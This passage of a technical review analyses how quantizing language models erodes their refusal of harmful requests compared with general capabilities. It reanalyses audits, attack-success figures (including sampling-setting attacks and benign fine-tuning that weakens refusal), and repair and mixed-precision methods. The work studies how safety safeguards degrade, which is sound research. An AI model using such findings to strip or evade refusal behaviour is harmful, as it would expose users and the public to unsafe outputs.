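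These points explain why the cosine can miss a change, but not why Kaya's projections, which would detect a uniform shift, did not predict behavior. Later layers turn the position along the refusal direction into logits for particular tokens, and quantization rounds those layers' weights too. An error there can move the threshold for refusal, or change the margin between a refusing and a complying token without changing that position.

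Recognizing harm and refusing to help can also occur separately. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) estimated which words a model is ready to produce just before it begins its reply. They counted words about danger or illegality and words about willingness to help, then checked how well each count separated 313 harmful prompts from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording. They scored this separation as the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one.

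In six models, 8-bit quantization changed the danger score by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, the danger score changed by less than 0.01 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the helpfulness score moved toward harmful prompts by 0.048 and 0.038. Despite this internal shift in the expected direction, the share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers' own behavioral test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that increased willingness to comply is the main weakness of quantized models.

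### Why cache rounding and weight rounding may differ

The evidence for the geometric idea comes mainly from quantizing the cache, and the evidence against it mainly from quantizing weights. This may be partly because the quantizers share scales differently. In the weight formats that Kaya and others tested, only small groups of weights share a scale, which limits the damage from outliers. The simple cache quantizer in Xu and colleagues' main experiments uses one scale for all the channels of a token. With KIVI's finer scales, Qwen lost 13.8% of its refusals at 4 bits instead of 90.3%. Much of the reported collapse therefore depends on a coarse quantizer, although Qwen still lost 62.1% of its refusals under KIVI at 2 bits.

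Cache errors act only through attention, where a distorted key can make the model attend to the wrong tokens, while weight errors also affect the feedforward blocks. Weight errors are the same for every prompt, so they can produce a consistent shift like the ones Kaya measured. The channel formula describes how a shared scale spreads error across a vector, but it does not cover such a shift, and it cannot explain the large refusal losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds whose weights already had fine-grained scales.

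## Refusal compared with general capabilities under quantization

Measurements inside a model have not settled whether quantization breaks refusal before other abilities. The direct test is to give the same quantized models both harmful requests and ordinary tasks. Several groups have done this since 2024, but their results conflict, partly because they measure losses in different ways.

### What "more fragile" means

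Suppose a model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and solves 600 of 1,000 mathematics problems. Quantization then flips 100 outcomes on each test, so churn is 10% on both. The model originally complied with only 20 harmful requests, so at least 80 of the flips on that test must be lost refusals. On the mathematics problems, gains and losses can cancel out and leave the score unchanged.

| | Harmful requests | Mathematics problems |
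| --- | --- | --- |
| Original successes | 980 | 600 |
| Successes lost | 80 | 50 |
| Successes gained | 20 | 50 |
| Change in rate | −6 points | 0 points |
| Share of original successes lost | 8.2% | 8.3% |

Going by the rates, only refusal suffered. But the build lost the same share of its original successes on both tests.

Let r be the original success rate, ℓ the share of original successes that quantization turns into failures, and g the share of original failures that it turns into successes. Then

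change in rate = (1 − r)g − rℓ.

In a given build, refusal is more fragile than a capability if ℓ is larger for refusal, after allowing for the flips that a rerun alone would cause. An audit should also report g, because a behavior can be unstable without getting worse. For example, Kaya's counts for Llama-3.2-3B on 400 adversarial prompts give an ℓ of 6% (13 of 220 non-compliant replies) and a g of 30% (54 of 180 compliant replies).

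Most audits publish only the rates before and after quantization, r and r'. These give a lower limit, ℓ ≥ (r − r')/r, because gains can offset losses in the net change. In the invented example, the limit is 6.1% for refusal and 0% for mathematics. Using this limit as an estimate therefore biases the comparison toward finding refusal more fragile whenever the model refuses nearly everything and has a middling score on the capability test.

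Guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores, since even a ruined model gets about 25% of four-option questions right. Subtracting 25 points from both the full-precision and quantized scores before comparing them corrects for this. Refusal rates have no such fixed floor, because a judge may count gibberish as either refusal or compliance.

### Ten builds that lost refusals but kept their quality

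The strongest evidence that refusal degrades before general capabilities comes from Kadadekar, who compared 51 combinations of model and format. The combinations cover six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, with GGUF formats from 16 bits down to 2, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar tested each combination on 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, questions and programming tasks. One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

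Kadadekar looked for builds that a quality check would approve even though refusal had fallen by at least 10 points. In nine, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, and a tenth narrowly missed that limit. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes the same 51 combinations and gives refusal rates from both keyword matching and an AI judge. Here are eight of the ten builds:

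| Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal, keywords | Change in refusal, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |
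| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 | −8.4 |

The other two are Mistral-7B under AWQ and GPTQ, which lost 15.9 and 12.3 points by keywords.

Builds are on this list because of losses measured by keyword matching. By the judge's figures, none of the three GGUF builds lost 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's statement that relabeling by a second AI judge left all ten builds in the same category. Keyword matching is especially unreliable for Mistral. It found refusals in 23.6% of the original model's replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. In a related experiment, Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143* attributes 73% of the flips that keyword matching detected to changes in wording that left the model's decision unchanged.

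The losses of refusal under AWQ and GPTQ are large whether refusals are counted by keywords or by the judge's labels. If quantization caused these losses, refusal was far more fragile than quality in these builds. By keywords, the original Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of the prompts and the GPTQ build refused 25.5%, so at least 73% of the original refusals were lost. By the judge's labels, at least 44% were lost.

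Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety tend to change together as a model loses precision. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. These mixed signs are a good reason not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test, but they don't show that the relationship truly differs between models, because noise would give nearly the same result. If the sign in each of six models were decided by a coin toss, a pairing would show both signs 97% of the time.

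### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Builds that refused less also tended to phrase their remaining refusals differently. Kadadekar combined four features of this wording into a score:

- the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening
- the share with an opening that no other refusal uses
- the entropy of the openings, which measures how varied they are
- the average length of a refusal.

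The score is a weighted sum of the size of each feature's change from the original model, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the builds. Features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals get larger weights. Kadadekar sends builds that score 0.10 or more for direct safety testing. This rule flagged all ten dangerous builds and left 23 of the 45 quantized builds in the low-risk group.

The result is in-sample because the same 45 builds were used to set the weights and scaling and to run the test. Kadadekar recalculated the weights and scaling with each build left out in turn and got the same outcome, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. Even without these limitations, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

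A much simpler rule, testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build, would do as well as the score on these data, catching all ten dangerous builds and leaving 22 untested. That rule also benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that the score may mostly be identifying formats. The score also saves less work than it seems to, because measuring the wording of refusals requires first generating replies to harmful prompts.

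### Why some builds scored higher than the original

Rounding normally makes a model slightly worse, but under GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by 8 points and its overlap in wording with the reference answers rose by 27.3 points. Banterhearts attributes these gains to lost refusals, because a model that complies with harmful prompts writes longer and more coherent text than one that declines. But the quality scores in Kadadekar's study come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, where there was little to refuse.

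A difference in software is more likely. The original models and GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library. The software as well as the precision therefore differed in every comparison between an AWQ or GPTQ build and its original. For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the "original" was already an 8-bit build.

Software matters most if it changes the text that the model receives. Chat models are designed for input in a template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Ollama adds the template automatically, but a Transformers script has to apply it explicitly. Without the template, a chat model behaves more like one that only continues text. It would probably refuse less often, and its answers might resemble the references more closely. A missing template could explain both the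 lost refusals and the higher quality scores in these runs, but this is conjecture.

Quantization must still have caused some of the drop in refusals. Both quantized builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B ran in Transformers, yet the AWQ build refused 59.5% of the prompts and the GPTQ build 36.4%, measured by keyword matching. Running the unquantized models through the same Transformers script would separate the two causes.

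Compression may also weaken a model's handling of the chat format. June Young Park, Seongwan Kim and Jaeho Lee studied this in *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026). According to Kaya, they wrote compliant openings into the model's side of the conversation in GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. A build with this weakness could refuse an ordinary harmful request but fail when someone tampers with the format.

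### Two results for Llama-3.2-3B

The sharpest conflict between audits concerns Llama-3.2-3B under AWQ. It lost 22.7 points of refusal in Kadadekar's study, while Kaya found no significant change.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWQ build | AutoAWQ, groups of 128 weights | mlx-lm, groups of 64 weights |
| Software for the original | Ollama | mlx-lm |
| Software for the AWQ build | Transformers | mlx-lm |
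| Prompts | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks | 400 jailbreaks |
| Original result, by judge | 100% refused | 45% complied |
| Change under AWQ | −22.7 points of refusal | +1.0 point of compliance |

The judges are probably not the cause. In Kadadekar's data, keyword matching and the judge agree on the size of the loss in refusal, even though the original refusal rate was 76.4% by keywords and 100% by the judge.

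The prompts can explain only part of the gap. When a model starts at 100% refusal, every flip is a loss, whereas flips in opposite directions could cancel out in Kaya's test. But a 22.7-point loss requires at least 22.7% of decisions to flip. In Kaya's test, the default 4-bit build of the same model flipped 16.8% of decisions, on prompts where the original was much closer to an even split between refusing and complying. A prompt set that includes plain harmful requests should produce fewer flips than that.

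The builds also differ in group size and AWQ program. Groups of 128 weights tend to produce larger rounding errors than groups of 64. Kaya's six random errors, each the size of 4-bit rounding error, changed this model's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. A shift three times as large from these differences would be surprising, though the prompts were not the same.

That leaves the software and the template as the most likely main cause. Kaya used the default template throughout, fixed the date that Llama's template inserts, and sent llama.cpp the same tokens as mlx-lm. The unquantized Llama model's compliance then differed by only 0.8 points between the two programs. Differences in the programs' arithmetic therefore seem to matter little when the input is identical. AWQ and GPTQ also produced almost the same loss in Kadadekar's Llama-3.2-3B builds, which fits this software and template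 explanation because both ran in Transformers.

Kaya's result has no bearing on whether refusal is more fragile than capabilities, because Kaya measured likelihood but ran no capability benchmark.

### Audits that found little change

Results have conflicted since at least 2024, when Junyuan Hong and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*, one of the first broad audits. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues' summary of the audit, compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

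Prasad and Pal (2026) found a similar result in a much larger test, reported in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, at six sampling temperatures, and used six AI judges to label about 322,000 replies. Under 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

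Temperature was a bigger problem than quantization. At a temperature of 1, one measure of how often the models' decisions changed reached 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate moved only modestly. The combined damage from quantization and temperature was mostly no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Prasad and Pal's results for AWQ are hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's, in which three of the five AWQ builds kept their quality but lost at least 15 points of refusal. The two audits used different models, and most of Kadadekar's were very small. SmolLM3-3B's result also resembles the cache-rounding results, in which the two models that refused least before rounding were among those that lost the most refusals at 4 bits.

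Model size may also matter. *MOMAT* (2026) compares models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, both with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. On two sets of harmful prompts, attack success rose by 4.4 and 3.0 points in the smaller model and fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points in the larger one. The paper calls this a safety collapse in small models, which is a strong term for increases of less than five points in a single model.

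Kharinaev and colleagues tried to rank quantization methods by safety, using 66 quantized versions of four models. According to Kaya, they found that no method was consistently the safest. This fits Kaya's finding that the direction of a shift depends on the particular rounding error.

### Methods that train the model again

Some quantization methods also train the model further, and training can damage refusal by itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, applied four methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AWQ involves no such training. AQLM fine-tunes the model after compressing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights to work at low precision, and QLoRA trains a small set of added weights. For the three training methods, the researchers used ten examples of ordinary, harmless conversation. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2:

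| Method | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| AWQ, high-temperature sampling | 29.8% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Under 4-bit QLoRA, refusal declined more than general helpfulness. The share of attacks that failed dropped from 99.7% to 57.7%, a relative loss of about 42%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 71.4 to 63.9, a relative loss of about 10%.

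Most of the damage seems to come from the training rather than from rounding. Rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so if rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit builds should have been much safer, but the two differ by less than 2 points under every training method. Earlier work also found that light fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Training on harmful examples made the result much worse, with attack success at 4 bits reaching 71% to 85%.

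Chen and colleagues measured the AWQ figures with altered sampling settings, which are an attack in their own right. Under those settings, the original model already failed 29.8% of the time. Against that baseline, 4-bit AWQ raised the failure rate by 12.6 points, whereas a comparison with the 0.3% rate would misleadingly suggest 42 points. Even 8-bit AWQ raised the rate by 9.3 points, much more than 8-bit rounding usually does, so part of the increase may come from sampling.

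### Refusal and capability in the same builds

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested Qwen3-4B in BF16, in 8 bits, under AWQ and in a plain 4-bit integer format. An AI judge scored 300 written replies on each of four tests, and the study also used multiple-choice tests. This table converts the results for the plain 4-bit build to the share of successes lost. Success on the first two tests means not doing what an unsafe or deceptive prompt asks.

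| Test | Original success | 4-bit success | Lower limit on share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.3% | 81.0% | 5% |
| Deceptive requests (DeceptionBench) | 57.3% | 46.3% | 19% |
| Explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 82.3% | 1% |
| Ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 66.0% | 57.7% | 13% |
| Exam questions (MMLU), above guessing | 46.6 points | 42.3 points | 9% |

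Refusal of unsafe requests declined less than the ability to handle ordinary ones, even though refusal started at a higher rate and so had more room to fall. With 300 prompts, the 4-point drop in refusal could easily be chance, but the 11-point drop on deceptive requests is harder to dismiss.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization degrades performance most on subtle tasks. SORRY-Bench contains more blatant violations, whereas many prompts in DeceptionBench are morally gray. InFoBench gives precise instructions, while WildChat contains vague requests from real users. These four results divide better into clear and borderline cases than into safety and capability, and borderline cases are also likely to have small margins.

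AWQ reduced the model's capability without weakening refusal. The quantized model complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original (11.0% compared with 14.7%), but its score for following explicit instructions fell by 5.7 points.

Whether refusal or general capability degrades more can also depend on the setup and the judge. In a separate test on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, a different judge put compliance at 35.9% for the original and 44.1% for the plain 4-bit build. By these figures, the 4-bit build lost at least 13% of the original's refusals, the same as its loss on ordinary requests.

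The smaller Qwen3-1.7B deteriorated more broadly in the 4-bit format. Its success on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, a loss of at least 78%. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, so it lost at least 48% of its refusals. But the researchers classed 42% of its replies on the same safety test as incoherent because they were so repetitive, up from 3%, so some of the replies that the judge counted as compliance may have been useless. This build would have failed a capability check before anyone tested its refusals.

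Developers also try to train away social bias, which can likewise change while perplexity barely changes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, compared three chat models at several levels of precision. At 4 bits, 2.5% to 5.6% of test items showed a bias that the original model had not shown, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. These percentages count items that became biased but not items that stopped being biased, so they can't establish a net shift toward bias.

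### When other abilities fail first, or refusal rises

Some 4-bit models perform poorly on long inputs. Anmol Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. On average, 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy by less than 1%, but 4-bit methods reduced it by as much as 59% on tasks with long inputs. They did not test refusal, so we can't tell whether it would have failed before long-context performance in those builds. But any comparison between refusal and general capabilities depends heavily on which capability is measured, because a build that does well on short exam questions may already have lost the ability to use a long document.

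Refusal can also become more common at low precision. The judge labeled 70.0% of Phi-2's replies to harmful prompts as refusals at 16 bits, 78.2% under Q3_K_S and 79.1% under Q2_K. Banterhearts suggests that the judge may have mistaken garbled replies from the Q2_K build for refusals.

Llama-3.2-3B's keyword-measured refusal rate also rose, from 76.4% to 95.0% under Q3_K_S. The judge's refusal rate was 100% from the start, so the model probably just began to phrase its refusals in ways that matched the keyword list.

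Refusal rates in Kaya's default 4-bit builds also changed in different directions on harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B refused more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on them fell by 8.6 points. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on the plain safe requests in XSTest fell by 6.4 points. A benchmark that penalizes needless refusals would count both drops as improvements. The same drift away from refusal can therefore raise a helpfulness score and lower a safety score, even if the model's abilities have not changed.

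### Results by bit width and method

The breakdown of Kadadekar's results by format uses the judge's labels and gives the largest change in refusal, in either direction, among the models tested:

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Builds rejected for deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
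| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

Quantizing to 8 bits usually preserves both refusal and capability, so there is little evidence that refusal fails first at that precision. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. Q4_K_M also did well in both studies, with no significant shift in either of the two models Kaya tested. Since this format also lowers standard benchmark scores only slightly, its results don't support the claim that 4-bit rounding in general damages refusal before capability.

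Under 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, whether refusal or general capabilities degrade more varies from build to build. Refusal degraded much more than quality in several of Kadadekar's builds, though the change of software may account for a good part of that. In Qwen3-4B under AWQ, refusal degraded less than instruction following. A faulty conversion can also severely damage both. Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B whose average −log p per token had risen by 9.3, which any perplexity check would have caught.

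At 2 and 3 bits, capabilities often fail too, and keyword matching can greatly exaggerate the loss of refusals. Llama-3.2-1B under Q2_K refused 36.8% of harmful prompts as measured by keyword matching, but 97.7% as measured by the judge. Q3_K_S lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics by about 9 points, which is more than it changed the judged refusal rate in any of Kadadekar's six models.

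The clearest cases of refusal failing before general capabilities involve additional training or coarse rounding of the KV cache, rather than weight rounding alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which included additional training, refusal collapsed even at 8 bits. Xu and colleagues found that coarse rounding of the KV cache made Mistral-7B lose refusals while its perplexity hardly changed. For ordinary 4-bit weights, the audits support testing refusal separately in every build, but not assuming that it will fail first.

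## Keeping high precision where errors matter

If an analysis correctly identifies where rounding causes harm, restoring high precision there should recover the lost behavior. Restoring the same amount of precision at random places should help much less. Mixed precision, normally used to save time or memory, can therefore also be used to test the analysis.

The six weights from the earlier sections show why it matters which weights are kept in high precision. With every input equal to 1, rounding moves their output from −0.04 to −0.10. The weights 0.04 and 0.56 have the largest rounding errors, 0.04 each. Restoring the exact value of the weight 0.04 moves the output to −0.06. Restoring 0.56 instead moves it to −0.14, even further from the correct −0.04, because that weight's error had been canceling some of the others.

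Some researchers choose where to put precision by estimating numerical error. Others start from the behavior they want to protect.

### Recomputing sensitive sums in small networks

El arar and colleagues worked with feedforward networks whose weights are already in 8 bits. Each layer computes φ(v), where v = Wh and φ is the activation function. They left the stored weights alone and varied only the precision in which the program adds up the products for each entry v_i. To first order, the relative error of output i is at most

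ε_i = κ_φ(v_i) · κ_i · (ε_sum,i + ε_prev) + ε_φ.

Here κ_i = (|W||h|)_i / |v_i| measures cancellation in the sum, and κ_φ is the condition number of the activation function. The other terms are the rounding error of the sum, the largest relative error in the previous layer's output, and the error from evaluating φ. Only the largest error in a layer enters the bound for the next one, so making an already accurate entry more accurate does not improve that bound. Higher precision should go to entries where κ_φ · κ_i is large.

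Computing these condition numbers accurately would cost more than it saved. The method therefore runs the whole layer in FP8, estimates the condition numbers from the result, and recomputes entry i in FP16 if

κ_φ(v_i) / |v_i| > τ,

where τ is a threshold the user sets. The numerator of κ_i has disappeared because it takes as much work as the layer itself and varies much less than |v_i|, so a constant can stand in for it. The program rounds the recomputed entries back to FP8 before the next layer.

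If FP8 arithmetic is twice as fast as FP16 and the program recomputes a share ρ of the sums in FP16, the calculation takes 0.5 + ρ times as long as using FP16 throughout. The method saves time only when ρ is below one half.

The tests used networks of three, five and eight layers that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero, a negative sum has κ_φ = 0, so its rounding error doesn't matter unless it changes the sign. Between 77% and 90% of the sums were negative. The mixed method matched FP16's accuracy while recomputing at most a quarter of the sums. With tanh, recomputing about 30% of the sums took 80% as much computation as FP16 and gave accuracy much better than FP8's but below FP16's.

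The method was tested against uniform FP8 and uniform FP16, but not against recomputing the same number of randomly chosen sums. The results therefore show that it works, but not how much the condition numbers contribute. The ReLU result may not carry over to chat models, because Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use a smooth activation called SiLU, v/(1 + e^(−v)). At v = −10, SiLU's condition number is about 9, although its output is only about −0.0005. A rule that protects the relative accuracy of every entry can therefore use higher precision for outputs that are practically zero.

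### Looking ahead to the softmax

*LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to transformers. Its method, look-ahead mixed precision, computes an intermediate result in low precision, then finds the smallest set of entries to recompute so that the next operation's condition number with respect to the remaining entries is at most τ.

Requiring every attention weight to be accurate causes the same trouble for softmax as it does for SiLU, because very negative scores have large relative errors but almost no weight. The researchers proved that simple ranking rules can fail badly under that requirement. They switched to limiting the total attention weight that moves, a problem with a simple solution.

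Suppose score z_j has a small relative error δ, so that it changes by δ|z_j|. Its attention weight p_j changes by p_j(1 − p_j)|z_j|δ, and all the other weights together change by the same amount in the opposite direction. The total movement is therefore 2p_j(1 − p_j)|z_j|δ, and LAMP recomputes the score if

2p_j(1 − p_j)|z_j| > τ.

Here is an invented example with four earlier tokens and τ = 0.1:

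| Score | Attention weight | Value of the criterion | Recompute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.0 | 61.5% | 3.79 | Yes |
| 7.5 | 37.3% | 3.51 | Yes |
| 4.0 | 1.1% | 0.09 | No |
| −9.0 | 0.0000025% | 0.0000005 | No |

If the program stores only four significand bits after the leading 1, neighboring numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart. If errors turn two tokens' scores of 8.0 and 7.5 both into 7.75, each token gets 49% of the attention, and the difference between them is lost. Turning a score of −9.0 into −8.5 is a larger error, but it only raises that token's share of the attention from 0.0000025% to 0.0000042%.

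Large scores don't always need high precision. If the four scores were 8, 1, 1 and −9, the first token would have 99.8% of the weight, its criterion would be 0.03, and LAMP would recompute nothing. LAMP recomputes more when attention is split between several tokens with large scores. The criterion is like a decision margin in that both identify near-ties.

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL, using 100 stretches of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They reduced the precision of the sums that produce the attention scores, did everything else in FP32, and compared the predictions with those of an all-FP32 model.

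| Share of scores recomputed in FP32 | Reduction in KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 12-fold |
| 1.6% | 83-fold |
| 7.6% | 385-fold |

These factors make the gain look larger than its effect on decisions would be. Under Felicio's square-root rule, an 83-fold reduction in KL would reduce the number of changed tokens about ninefold.

With τ = 0.1, the method recomputed 0.9% of the scores, which brought BF16 sums as close to the FP32 model as sums with three more bits of precision. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect. Recomputing the scores with the most cancellation, measured by the ordinary condition number of each sum, did not help either. So the benefit came from taking the subsequent softmax into account, and analyzing each sum in isolation would have selected the wrong scores.

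The results held for computer code and scientific papers, and even for text with its tokens in random order. They were weaker for a smaller GPT-2 model. For practical use, the researchers also tried a simpler rule that doesn't require the softmax denominator:

|z_j| e^(z_j) > τ · max_i |z_i| e^(z_i).

With four significand bits and about 5.5% to 6% of scores recomputed, this rule recovered 96% of the perplexity loss on school mathematics problems, 87% on code and 62% on Wikipedia text. The original losses were small, at most 1.5%. On a set of science questions, low precision reduced accuracy only from 56.1% to 55.8%, a drop too small to test whether LAMP restores an ability.

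### Applying the rule to blocks of scores

Modern software rarely computes a whole row of attention scores at once. To save memory, FlashAttention, the standard method, processes the tokens in tiles and keeps only a running maximum and a running sum for each query, so the final weights p_j are unknown until the last tile. The hardware also multiplies matrices in blocks, so it can't efficiently recompute a single score.

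*LAMPAttention* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to these constraints. Each tile of 64 keys has four blocks. The program first computes all four in 8 bits, then uses two steps to select which ones to recompute in 16 bits.

The first step protects the running maximum, because an error there affects every weight. A block stays in 8 bits only if, for every query,

running maximum > largest score in the block + δ · |running maximum|,

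where δ is a safety margin. Otherwise, the program recomputes the block and updates the maximum. The second step keeps as many of the remaining blocks as possible in 8 bits, subject to

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ τ for every query,

where the sum covers the scores left in 8 bits and the p_i are the weights as they stand after this tile. With only four blocks, the program can simply try all the combinations. At τ = 1 the second step does nothing, since the sum is always below 1.

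The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. No current chip adds numbers in 8 bits as the method requires, so they simulated the arithmetic and did not measure speed. These are the accuracies on MMLU with τ = 0.5:

| Model | All 8-bit | Mixed 8- and 16-bit | 32-bit | Tiles with two or more blocks recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.61% | 78.51% | 79.93% | 30% |
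| Gemma 3 12B | 36.18% | 58.99% | 76.54% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55% | 83.55% | 83.44% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.25% | 74.12% | 78.40% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.98% | 78.84% | 81.69% | 24% |

Unlike the GPT-2 test, this one started with serious damage, and the method repaired most of it in four of the five models. The fifth, Gemma 3 12B, recovered only 57% of its lost accuracy. The recomputed share was also much larger than LAMP's 1%. Counting single blocks as well, it was between 17% and 35% of all blocks, partly because one sensitive score forces the program to recompute its whole block.

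Most of the recovery came from the first step. Using only the second step produced a similar trade-off, and Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that both steps find the same important blocks. They report no control with randomly chosen blocks, and this omission matters more here because the method recomputes so many blocks.

More precision did not always produce a higher score. On one set of science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 61.9% in 8 bits, 60.2% with the mixed method and 60.9% in 32 bits. With 25 worked examples in the prompt, the scores rose with precision, as expected, from 67.6% to 73.1% to 73.2%. Small differences like those in the first test probably come from flipped answers that happened not to cancel out.

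### Why these methods cannot yet say anything about refusal

None of the three studies tested refusal. The image classifiers don't respond to requests, GPT-2 has no safety training, and the Gemma 3 models were the base versions. The Qwen3 models do refuse harmful requests, but the researchers measured only perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy.

All three methods make the additions inside a calculation more accurate but leave the stored numbers as they are. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, nearly all the change came from the rounding error E in those stored numbers, so even if these methods worked perfectly, they could not repair the refusal losses in weight-quantized builds. To repair those losses, a method has to change which weights the program rounds or how it rounds them.

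### Q-resafe and safety-critical weights

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues developed alongside their audit, changes the weights. It first gives the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. It then labels each of the original model's replies (y⁺) as better than the quantized model's reply to the same prompt (y⁻), so no person has to judge them.

The program then scores each weight by

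I_ij = |Q_ij · ∂L/∂Q_ij|,

where Q is the quantized weight matrix and L is −log of the probability of a reply, and averages the scores over the prompts. This estimates how much L would change if the weight were set to zero. It isn't an estimate of the damage from rounding, which to first order is E_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij. A large weight that happened to round exactly can have a high score although its rounding did no harm.

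The last step trains the highest-scoring weights with direct preference optimization, by minimizing

−log sigmoid(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

π is the model under repair, π₀ is the quantized model before repair, and β sets the strength of the preference. The training adds a low-rank correction to the selected weights and rounds it to the same low-precision format, so the repaired model stays in 4 bits.

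The next table gives results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on harmless conversations. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model scored 0.3% and 6.65.

| Share of weights open to training | Attack success | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
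| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Training a fifth of the weights removed about 70% of the excess attack success, but full repair required training 60% of them, which is hard to call a small set of safety-critical weights. A random fifth might also have done well, but the researchers did not test one. The clear benefit of selecting weights is shorter training. Ordinary preference optimization, which does not select weights, reduced a QLoRA build's attack success to the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took three times as long.

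The training also raised helpfulness above the original model's, so it did more than undo the effects of quantization. The repair cut attack success in other formats too, from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4 and from 19.2% to 5.2% for an 8-bit method.

### Keeping the selected weights in 16 bits

One experiment in the same paper comes close to the test described at the start of this section. Chen and colleagues skipped the training, kept the highest-scoring weights in 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. They measured attack success under six altered sampling settings, which weaken refusal even in the original model. The averages are:

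| Build | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16-bit | 24.6% | 9.7% | 6.65 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.4% | 15.9% | 6.51 |
| Selected weights in 16 bits, rest in 4 | 25.0% | 10.3% | 6.52 |

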